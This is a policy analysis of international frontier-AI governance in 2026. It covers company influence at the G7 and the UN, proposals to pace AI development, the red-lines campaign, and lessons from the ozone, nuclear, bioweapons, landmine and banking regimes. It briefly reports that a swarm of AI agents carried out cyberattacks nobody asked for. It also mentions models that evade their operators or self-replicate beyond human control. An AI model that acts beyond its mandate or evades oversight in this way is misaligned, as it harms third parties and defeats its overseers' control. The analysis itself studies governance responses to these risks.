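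Hosts also worry about losing access to AI. Five days before the G7 leaders' lunch at Évian in June 2026, an American order led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI" (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). Axios' *New global order* (2026) reports that many of the leaders met separately with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and repeatedly told him they wanted AI companies as dependable partners.

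International forums give companies contact with the people who will regulate them and buy from them, and a chance to argue for the same rules everywhere. A developer that must describe one security incident in seven formats for seven governments has a legitimate reason to want a single form, which would also make the reports easier to compare.

Companies probably did much to shape the Seoul commitments, although no drafting history appears to be public. The commitments asked other companies to do roughly what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already doing, and let each company set its own thresholds. The British and South Korean hosts still gained something, since nine more companies went on to publish frameworks.

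Companies have more power over the wording of a voluntary pledge than over the wording of a law. Any company at the Seoul summit could have refused to sign a stricter text, and the hosts would then have had to choose between weakening it and accepting fewer signatories. The EU did not need companies' consent in the same way, since the AI Act applies to Meta even though Meta refused to sign the code of practice.

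### The lunch at Évian

On 17 June 2026, the last day of the G7 summit, about a dozen technology executives joined the leaders for a working lunch. Besides Altman, they included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Alexandr Wang of Meta and Arthur Mensch of Mistral AI. France had also invited smaller developers from Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and India.

The lunch was closed to the press, but several remarks have become public. Altman told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." He asked for an international forum that would set accepted standards for testing and give expert, impartial analysis of risks. Hassabis wanted a US-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies.

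Amodei's proposal was more openly geopolitical. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* cites anonymous sources who told CNBC that he favoured structured access to frontier models and a chip trade that excludes China. Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead such a coalition, although Canada had announced a plan that same month to help middle powers develop alternatives to the big AI companies.

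OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that agreeing on standards could help ensure "continued access to the frontier models", according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). This would give other governments a strong reason to adopt the standards. It would also give the United States considerable power over those governments, because American officials could threaten to cut off any that wanted stricter rules.

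The lunch produced no binding commitments. In the Brookings commentary *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former head of the American telecommunications regulator, calls the executives' offer self-serving but worth accepting if civil society and governments help write the standards and someone enforces them. He also wants standards for how companies behave in the market, such as whether they give independent developers fair access to computing power. He expects companies to prefer purely technical standards, which would let governments appear to act without changing much.

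The Financial Action Task Force, one of Wheeler's examples, shows how governments could enforce common standards without a treaty. The G7 set it up in 1989 to write standards against money laundering, and countries that fall short can be blacklisted, which damages their standing in financial markets. For AI, G7 governments could agree on a set of safety tests and each pass a law barring companies from selling a frontier model that had not gone through them. The common standard would still not be legally binding, but the national laws would bind any company selling in those countries.

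### The AI for Good Global Commission

In July 2026 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology, launched the AI for Good Global Commission, in which executives sit alongside heads of state. Its chairs are President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce. Benioff told Axios that the commission would bring together the people who build AI, deploy it, shape policy and "represent communities" (*UN launches "AI for Good" commission*, 2026).

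The membership leans heavily towards business. ITEdgeNews' *President Kagame, Salesforce CEO Benioff and ITU Secretary-General launch AI for Good* lists the 44 founding members, who can be grouped as follows:

| Background | Members | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and investment funds | 27 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Pfizer, ZTE |
| National governments | 8 | Presidents of Rwanda, Estonia and Iceland; ministers from Nigeria and Singapore |
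| International organisations | 6 | ITU, UNESCO, World Trade Organization |
| Non-profit groups | 2 | The B Team, Human Technology Foundation |
| Industry associations | 1 | GSMA, for mobile operators |

No member represents a university, a trade union or a digital rights group, and one of the two non-profit groups, the B Team, is made up of business leaders. No one from the American or Chinese government is on the list either.

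During the week of the commission's first meeting, more than 45 organisations and experts objected in ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026). They asked for independent seats for civil society and academics, and for a regular way to contribute their expertise to the commission's work. They pointed out that the ITU has spent more than two decades promoting internet governance in which those groups take part alongside governments and companies.

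The AI for Good Global Commission has since said that more members will join, but it has not said who. What appears to be an earlier version of its web page lists civil society among the groups whose leaders the commission brings together. A later version, *About the Commission*, lists only government, business and international institutions.

The commission cannot make rules, so the companies on it have not gained control over any. It meets once a year and issues "calls to action". At the first meeting, on 8 July, members called for urgent action on trust, access and the use of AI against global problems, according to ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026). The risk is that executives will help decide which problems the UN system works on, while their critics have to write letters from outside.

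### Have companies captured the process?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains so much influence over its rules that they serve it instead of the public. The charge comes up often at AI summits. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) describes corporate capture at the ITU's annual AI summit, where almost half the speakers in 2025 came from technology companies. It also cites the journalist Karen Hao, who argued in New Delhi that Sam Altman's support for "regulation" amounts to support for voluntary standards.

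Speaker lists show who got attention, but they don't show who changed a text. The better evidence of company influence comes from lobbying over domestic and EU laws:

- In 2022 OpenAI told European officials that the AI Act should not treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves, according to documents that TIME obtained and reported on in June 2023. The final act did not treat them that way, though it gave their developers separate duties.
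- In November 2023, weeks after endorsing the Bletchley declaration, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct in place of binding rules for the models underlying AI products. The French developer Mistral AI had lobbied for lighter rules. The proposal failed, and the act kept binding duties for these models.
- In August 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should handle frontier risks. Google and Meta also objected. Anthropic, which had won amendments, said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it.

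These cases show that companies have tried to weaken binding rules, with mixed success. No summit host had proposed a binding text for companies to oppose, so the cases do not show that companies stopped the summits from producing binding rules. In the Council of Europe's talks, which aimed at a treaty, negotiators ended up letting each state decide whether to apply the treaty's obligations to companies. That suited the industry, but public accounts mostly attribute it to the United States and other governments. Lobbyists may have persuaded those governments beforehand, which would be hard to see from outside.

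Bot Populi's *AI regulation talk*, an essay on AI governance from a Global South perspective, goes too far in dismissing the Seoul commitments as empty promises that never materialized, since twelve companies did publish frameworks. The essay is more convincing when it says that governments in New Delhi kept relying on industry's voluntary measures despite mounting evidence against them.

### When companies ask for rules

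In 2026 many people at the leading companies began asking governments for help slowing down. In July, 1,171 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. They warned that AI may soon automate AI research, and that competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone.

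The employees asked for the ability to slow down, which is less than asking for a slowdown or a treaty. If governments wanted a pause next year, they would still need ways to check that others were keeping to it. Many of those ways do not exist yet, so meeting the employees' request would help even a government that has not decided whether it wants a pause.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing three steps: placing outside evaluators inside each frontier company with access much like an employee's, coordinating among companies in democracies, and attempting to coordinate with authoritarian governments. His reasons for the change were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. Anthropic committed to the first step.

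*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the call. Axios reported that Hassabis also backed it.

In late November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined an American law covering risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and the overall pace of development. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

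The proposals from company leaders and staff differ in how far they would bind anyone:

| Proposal in 2026 | Who made it | Would it bind companies? | How companies could benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| International forum on testing standards | Altman, June | Not by itself | One set of tests for many markets |
| US-led standards body | Hassabis, June | Not by itself | Common standards led by Google's home government |
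| US-led coalition on access and chips | Amodei, June | Unclear | A large shared market and weaker Chinese rivals |
| International tools for pacing AI research | 1,171 employees, July | No | A way out of the pressure to race |
| American law on frontier AI | Amodei, November | Yes | The same limits for competitors |

Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture". Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) also raises the possibility that companies want rules to protect their market position and keep out competitors.

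Regulation could favor the leading AI companies in two ways. The first is through compliance costs. Suppose audits and evaluators cost every frontier developer $50 million a year. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while a newcomer with $200 million would spend 25%. Legislators can reduce this problem by exempting small companies, as California did when it limited some duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The second is that a limit on the speed of AI development could preserve the current ranking of companies. Karpf notes that Anthropic is winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he objects to letting the industry police itself.

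But a company that sincerely feared the technology would ask for much the same law. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, partly because less careful rivals might take the lead, and a law that also bound those rivals would remove that reason. Amodei's motives are therefore a poor guide to whether his plan is good. It matters more who would set the limits, whether evaluators could report to the government without the company's permission, and whether small developers would be exempt where the danger is low. Sacks's objection would be much stronger against a law that left those decisions to the companies.

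The response in Washington also suggests that AI executives have less influence than the capture argument implies. In September, *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) described consensus on federal AI regulation as almost unimaginable that year. According to *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026), lawmakers and White House officials saw the current AI leaders as a political liability by October. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the November proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

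Companies may find it easier to stop a law than to get one passed, because a bill has to survive many votes and negotiations and an opponent needs to win only one of them. Some executives have also learned that governments can still interfere when there are no rules. Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, reports that AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation agenda were complaining by June that his improvised crackdown was worse than anything Biden had proposed.

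### Who attended, and who could change the text

Attendance has grown enormously since Bletchley, but the figures are not directly comparable because Bletchley was by invitation only and New Delhi was open to the public.

| Meeting | Recorded attendance | Access for civil society |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | About 100 | A small number of invited participants |
| Paris, 2025 | Over 1,000 | Seats on a steering committee and working groups; restricted access to the main summit |
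| New Delhi, 2026 | 600,000 | Working groups, accredited sessions and public entry; shut out on the leaders' day |
| UN Dialogue in Geneva, 2026 | 2,200 to 4,200, depending on the count | Over 1,000 organisations of all kinds; written submissions and consultations; vetted delegates |

Before the first summit opened at Bletchley, more than 100 organisations and experts, including trade unions and human rights groups, signed an open letter to the British prime minister calling it a missed opportunity. They objected that it excluded the workers and communities most affected by AI and focused on speculative future risks. Computer Weekly quoted a leader of the TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions, as saying that "tech bros and politicians" should not be the only people to shape the future of AI.

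In New Delhi, organisers gave civil society groups far more room, including sessions on the main programme, but the groups could not attend the prime minister's address to heads of state and senior executives. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) calls the general pattern a "participation paradox", in which hosts increasingly invite campaigners to speak but leave them out when setting the agenda and making decisions. Two of the groups behind this assessment took part in New Delhi themselves, running a side event for more than 400 people.

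To influence a declaration, campaigners need to see the draft while it can still change. EU governments received the draft New Delhi declaration before the summit, but there is no public sign that campaigners received it or could propose amendments. The summit's working groups accepted outside contributions, but Hickok and colleagues found little connection between those discussions and the main decisions.

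The companies' voluntary New Delhi pledge on testing models in more languages shows that campaigners had some influence. They had asked for something specific that companies could do without giving up much.

The UN Dialogue in Geneva gave civil society an earlier say by letting groups comment on how the organisers should run the event, as well as on AI itself. Aneja and Gupta praise this approach but say it is unclear how much the suggestions will count. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports that participants at a meeting after the Dialogue asked for more openness about how organisers shape the agenda and use submissions. The Dialogue did not produce an agreed text, so nobody could propose amendments to one.

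Getting to the meetings was also a problem. Richardson reports complaints from African delegates that high visa refusal rates keep African experts out of global meetings. Alanoca and Okolo expect visas and costs to be obstacles again when the summit series reaches Geneva in 2027. The timing of the New Delhi summit was another problem, because it coincided with Chinese New Year and the start of Ramadan.

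The summit series has no permanent secretariat, so a group that wants to influence the 2028 summit does not know who will write the agenda, when a draft will exist or where to send comments. Large companies can keep staff ready for whichever host comes next, but few charities can.

### The red lines call and its deadline

Campaigners' most direct attempt to get a binding agreement is the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Maria Ressa, now co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, announced it in September 2025 during the General Assembly's high-level week. More than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, signed it at the launch. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international limits that AI must never cross, with strong enforcement.

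A red line is a ban that applies however useful the forbidden act is. The campaign's examples include letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons and releasing systems that can copy themselves without human control. The signatories left the choice of red lines to governments, which probably made it easier for people with different worries to sign.

With less than four weeks left, governments have not reached such an agreement and are not negotiating one. The closest they have come is partial, non-binding statements, such as the 2024 understanding between the United States and China on nuclear weapons and November's Paris Call. CeSIA, which helped to organise the red lines campaign, found the Paris Call too weak.

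Support for red lines has outlasted the timetable in the 2025 call. Aneja and Gupta want the UN Dialogue to work towards mandatory disclosure and "enforceable red lines", and participants at the meeting after the Geneva session also discussed red lines. A new deadline would need a forum where governments have agreed to negotiate, which the 2025 call did not have.

### Disagreement over which harms come first

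Many campaigners want binding rules but disagree about what the rules should cover. Some prioritize harms that AI already causes, such as surveillance, unfair decisions about workers, and sexual images made without consent. Others prioritize the possible loss of control over future systems, because a large enough disaster could be permanent.

The TUC and the digital rights groups behind the Bletchley letter are mostly on the first side. So is the Bot Populi essay, which calls for a binding global agreement based on "common but differentiated responsibilities", meaning that those who have more power and did more of the damage should carry more of the burden. The essay also criticises governments for having narrowed "safety" by the Seoul summit to dangers such as help with chemical and biological weapons.

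The AI Futures Project is on the second side. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, considers Amodei's plan a step in the right direction but thinks it relies too little on other countries. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China. He wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt to negotiate an international slowdown.

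The disagreement affects what a treaty would contain. A limit on the computing power used in training would not help a delivery driver dismissed by a small scoring program, and a right to human review of that dismissal would not stop a company from building a system it cannot control. Negotiators with time for only one of these subjects have to choose, and a government that wants neither can cite the disagreement as a reason to wait.

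The two sides agree on more than it appears from their arguments. They can both support independent testing, mandatory incident reports and public disclosure, because outsiders need the information these provide, whether the problem is a biased hiring tool or a model that evades its operators. People from both sides supported the call for AI red lines. Most non-governmental groups that wrote to the UN ranked safety first, although they may have meant different things by it.

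### Does wider participation help?

No study seems to have tested whether wider participation makes a binding AI agreement more likely, and in theory it could help or hurt. Campaigners can expose a weak draft and give sympathetic governments arguments and public support. They usually have no vote, so they cannot block an agreement as an extra state could under a consensus rule. But wider participation could also lengthen the list of subjects, leaving negotiators with a broad text that requires little.

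The two sets of AI talks that aimed at a treaty give some evidence of how much companies and civil society matter. The Council of Europe produced a convention even though it reportedly kept campaigners out of much of the drafting, but the text is weak on companies. In the autonomous weapons talks, campaigners spent more than a decade building support and won over most of the state parties, or at least made them open to negotiating. Russia could still block a mandate to negotiate.

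Campaigners therefore seem more likely to affect the outcome where a majority can decide, as in the UN General Assembly or a national parliament. Persuading one more supporter would not have changed the result in Geneva while Russia objected. By contrast, the Council of Europe's convention needs only a few more ratifications to enter into force, so campaigners could bring it into effect by persuading the governments and parliaments of a few countries, without convincing the United States, Russia or China.

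## How did other technologies come under binding rules?

Governments have accepted binding rules on other dangerous technologies, sometimes alongside a Cold War enemy and once without the largest military powers. Five cases help test the explanations for the lack of such rules on frontier AI. Four are treaties, and the fifth, the Basel banking accords, became law in more than 100 countries without a treaty.

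### Ozone: limits before the substitutes were ready

In 1974 scientists first linked chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals then found in most fridges and spray cans, to damage to the ozone layer. Producers disputed the science for about a decade. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed governments to research and cooperation but set no limits. In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

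In 1987 the head of UNEP, the UN's environment agency, told the Montreal Protocol's negotiators that scientists had appeared divided at the previous round, and that American and European delegates had gone home with quite different predictions of ozone loss. The fund for poorer countries came three years after the protocol. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, simplifies this history when it attributes the protocol's success to a clear scientific consensus, alternative technologies and financial help for poorer countries.

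The substitutes were not ready either. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, describes how DuPont, the largest CFC producer, broke with the rest of the industry in 1986 and backed an international cap on the growth of emissions. It had spent about $70 million on substitutes in the 1970s, so it had reason to think it could make them. But in 1988 observers did not expect producers to sell the leading replacement for fridges before 1993. DuPont then raised its research spending to more than $45 million a year and brought its own date forward to the end of 1990. The limits therefore seem to have sped up the development of substitutes. Falkner stresses that companies' technical choices also largely set the pace at which governments later tightened the treaty.

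The Montreal Protocol could not take effect until countries with at least two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled had joined. The original trade rule, which the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* reproduces, required parties to stop importing CFCs from non-parties within a year of the treaty's entry into force. A country that stayed out to sell CFCs would therefore have lost most of its customers. Every UN member has since joined.

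Under the Montreal Protocol, countries report their own production and trade of ozone-depleting gases, but scientists can also measure these gases in the air. In 2018 such measurements revealed new emissions of one banned CFC. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances under the Montreal Protocol, according to the Ozone Secretariat. But at their November 2026 meeting, the parties were still trying to explain why the atmosphere contains more of one greenhouse gas, HFC-23, than countries' reports imply, and they could not agree on terms for new monitoring stations. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that the treaty's exemption for chemicals used as raw materials was based on an assumption of low emissions that has not held. The 2026 ozone hole was the seventh largest in 48 years,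 but NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency, attributes its size to unusual weather and says it would have been even larger without the cuts.

### Nuclear weapons: restraint mostly for others

After Hiroshima and Nagasaki, governments knew what the bomb could do, but their first attempt to control it failed. The American Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put an international body in charge of all dangerous nuclear activities. One of the 43 works reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance.

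Ireland proposed an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons at the UN in 1958. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted drafts in 1965 and signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1968. It entered into force in 1970, after those two countries, Britain and 40 others had ratified it. By then each superpower could destroy the other, and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading further.

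The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required much less of its sponsors than of its other members. The five recognised nuclear powers kept their weapons and accepted only a vague duty to negotiate on disarmament, while other members promised never to acquire any. This makes the treaty a poor model for a pause in frontier AI development, which would require the United States and China to restrain themselves. It would suit a deal to stop other countries from building frontier models, but those countries would have good reason to resent such a deal.

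Inspections also took time. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, but its model inspection agreement under the NPT dates from the early 1970s, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) calls the agency's record extraordinarily successful apart from Iraq in the late 1980s, but says it could not help reverse North Korea's programme. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, whereas nine have them now. The NPT deserves some of the credit, as do the superpowers' promises to defend their allies.

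### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

Britain proposed a separate ban on biological weapons in 1968, and President Nixon ended the American offensive programme the next year. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975, once 22 states, including the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, had ratified it. Giving up biological weapons seemed a small sacrifice because military planners doubted that such weapons would be much use to a country that already had nuclear ones.

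The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A government that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto. The Soviet Union expanded its secret biological weapons programme after signing. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

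*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) finds in its survey of earlier treaties that none of the convention's 189 parties has ever withdrawn. This is weak evidence of compliance, since a state that can cheat without being detected has no need to leave.

Governments spent the second half of the 1990s negotiating an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention. The American drug industry lobbied against it for fear of losing trade secrets, and the United States rejected the draft in 2001. AI developers would have a similar worry about their own trade secrets. Even strong inspection powers can go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a party demand an inspection of another party's sites, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that no such "challenge inspection" has taken place.

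### Landmines: a treaty among the willing

In 1996 the parties to the 1980 convention on conventional weapons, which now hosts the autonomous weapons talks, tightened its rules on landmines but could not agree on a ban. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign one, and 122 states did. The treaty needed ratification by any 40 states and took effect in March 1999. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not join.

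Parties to the Mine Ban Treaty report every year on their stockpiles and minefields, and campaigners publish their own findings on compliance. Members have destroyed more than 55 million mines. The ban could work without the major powers because a country that clears its own fields protects its own farmers, even if Russia keeps using mines. A treaty limiting frontier AI would not protect its members in the same way, since a model trained in a country outside the treaty could still harm people in countries that joined.

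After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, some members decided that keeping the ban on anti-personnel mines was too great a risk to their security. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice in 2025 and have since left the treaty.

### Banks: national law without a treaty

Central bankers from a group of rich countries set up the Basel Committee in 1974, after a German bank collapsed and left foreign banks unpaid. A debt crisis in developing countries in 1982 showed that many large banks held little capital. Regulators in Washington wanted higher capital requirements, but American banks objected that Japanese competitors would undercut them. In January 1987 the United States and Britain proposed a common standard, and countries whose banks did business in New York and London had reason to adopt it.

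The committee's members, from twelve countries, adopted the first accord in July 1988. It set a minimum for the capital international banks should hold by the end of 1992, equal to 8% of their risk-weighted assets. A bank with $100 million in ordinary company loans needed $8 million of capital. The accord had no legal force until national regulators gave it some, much as governments did with the money-laundering standards of the Financial Action Task Force.

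National supervisors check the banks, and since 2012 the committee has reviewed whether members' rules match the standards. Under the accords, banks increased their capital but also moved risks to where they did not count under the rules. The accords did not prevent the 2008 financial crisis. The last part of the third accord was due in January 2023, but the United States, Britain and the EU all missed that date.

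### Four conditions, and where AI stands

Explanations of why international rules succeed or fail tend to rely on the same four conditions. The marks for the historical cases describe the situation when governments agreed on the text.

| | Shared view of the harm | Few essential parties | Workable verification | Tolerable cost of restraint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Near-complete phase-out |
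| NPT | Yes | Partly: two to start it, many to make it work | Partly, better later | Yes, as the nuclear powers kept their weapons | Slow spread, with exceptions |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Nearly universal, but secretly broken |
| Ottawa treaty | Yes, among members | No party was essential | Partly | Yes, for members | Large reductions; recent departures |
| Basel accords | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, with four years to adjust | Widely adopted, often gamed |
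| **Frontier AI, 2026** | **Partly** | **Yes, for now** | **Partly** | **No for limits on capability; yes for reporting duties** | **No treaty** |

AI is rated "partly" on having a shared view of the harm because expert reports agree on many of the risks, but governments have not agreed on what to limit. AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima, and a 2024 comparison of AI and nuclear technology in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists lists as one difference that AI has not yet caused mass deaths. The ozone talks suggest that governments can sign a treaty before experts fully agree, but those governments did agree on which chemicals to cut.

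An AI treaty would need few essential parties for now, because the United States and China have most of the computing power. That number may grow if chipmaking spreads, and a treaty on the use of downloadable models would have to involve far more countries.

Compliance with an AI agreement would be easier to verify than it was for biological weapons, but harder than it is for CFCs. Inspectors could find most large data centres but could not reliably detect hidden ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical access to data centres can often substitute for verification technology that does not exist yet. Governments would have to be quite open to inspectors. The Soviet Union refused on-site inspections for much of the Cold War, and the arms agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other intelligence instead.

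Some rules would burden countries and developers more than others. A duty to report serious incidents would be a very small burden. A limit on training would be a larger one, because neither the United States nor China wants to fall behind, and developers have no substitute to sell in place of their most capable models. The nearest equivalent of DuPont's new chemicals would be a way to build models that are nearly as useful and reliably safe. Finke considers making such a method a condition for relaxing a limit on training, but nobody has one.

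Of the four conditions, only a tolerable burden was present in every case. Governments concluded one treaty without verification and another without the major powers. This reasoning could be circular, because it is easy to call a burden tolerable once governments have accepted it. But some of the evidence that the burden was tolerable predates the signing of the treaties. DuPont had already worked on substitutes, and military planners had already concluded that biological weapons were of little use to them.

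Five agreements that governments reached also cannot show which conditions are enough to produce an agreement. The Baruch Plan offers a rough check. It dealt with a widely feared weapon and had two essential parties, but it failed because the Soviet Union would have had to give up its bomb project while the Americans kept what they had learned.

### Do the comparisons hold?

Supporters of an AI treaty often cite the nuclear and chemical weapons regimes as models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) considers them the strongest precedents because both combine legal duties with inspections. Critics reply that AI is too different. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, calls it a "category error" to apply arms control, which counts and caps weapons, to a general-purpose capability. In its view, countries are really competing over inputs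 such as computing power, chip factories and talent.

That objection is strong against a treaty that treats AI models like missiles but weaker against one that limits inputs, because two of the three inputs on the think tank's list are physical and countable. CFCs were also useful in many industries, from refrigeration to electronics, so the Montreal Protocol limited the substances themselves rather than each use. But producers then found replacements for most of those uses.

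Private industries have also come under international rules before. Companies made CFCs, and most of the banks under the Basel rules were private. In both cases, governments agreed among themselves and then bound the companies through national law. Industries can resist, as the failed inspection protocol for biological weapons shows, but they do not always succeed.

Precedents help less with AI's intangibility. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently. No comparable test can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm. Hatz adds, from the works she reviewed, that chips give off no radiation to detect and that a trained model can leak and spread with no direct nuclear parallel. A limit on training would therefore do little about dangerous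 models already released.

Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* suggests comparing AI with other technologies that do not work by physical force, such as the internet, where controls have been looser and less binding. This usefully corrects the focus on bombs. Radio is a partial exception. Binding international regulations allocate frequencies, and governments mostly obey them because interference hurts everyone.

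Hatz defends the nuclear analogy even where it fits badly, arguing that it gives researchers a vocabulary for rivalry and deterrence, helps them avoid approaches that failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. These points seem right, but they don't help estimate whether an AI treaty would work. The most useful lesson from the Baruch Plan is that a rival will reject a deal that locks in someone else's lead. Countries that are behind already face suspicion too. The National Institute for Public Policy argues that China gains a net advantage by slowing everyone else down while it catches up.

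### Is three years slow?

Three years after Bletchley, the lack of an agreement is not unusual compared with the five cases, but a draft is fairly late.

| | Problem reaches the agenda | Formal talks, proposal or draft | Text agreed or signed | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 1974, warning about CFCs | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 |
| NPT | 1945, Hiroshima | August 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 |
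| Biological Weapons Convention | 1925, ban on use in war | July 1969 | April 1972 | March 1975 |
| Ottawa treaty | 1992, campaign begins | October 1996 | December 1997 | March 1999 |
| First Basel accord | 1982, debt crisis | January 1987 | July 1988 | End of 1992 (deadline) |
| Frontier AI | 2023, Bletchley | None | None | None |

Most of the delay came before governments began to negotiate the text that succeeded. Those negotiations then took between nine months and three years. The starting dates are debatable, and the nuclear row does not show the failed Baruch Plan, which the United States presented only ten months after Hiroshima. No government has presented a comparable plan for frontier AI.

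AI could change a great deal over intervals this long. At its recent rate of growth, the computing power used to train frontier models would increase 32-fold in the time between the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol. Finke estimates the American lead over China at around seven months, which is shorter than any of the negotiations in the table, so the leading country might change before talks ended.

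In Vienna, governments agreed to study ozone loss first and set limits later. Finke would reverse that order for AI, arguing that AI grows exponentially, whereas ozone loss was slow and roughly linear. Countries would immediately impose a five-year cap on the computing power used in training, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for safely relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end.

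Finke's proposal would also let a country leave with four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, and members would need time to respond if an outsider started building one. The short notice protects members from outsiders but makes them less sure of each other. In a study he cites, about 72% of 86 international agreements had a longer notice period.

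The Montreal Protocol is a precedent for a treaty whose parties can update its limits. They can vote by qualified majority to tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, and the new limits bind every party after about six months without another round of ratification. They have done this repeatedly since 1990. Even six months is a long time for AI, though, because the computing power used in frontier training doubles in about that time.
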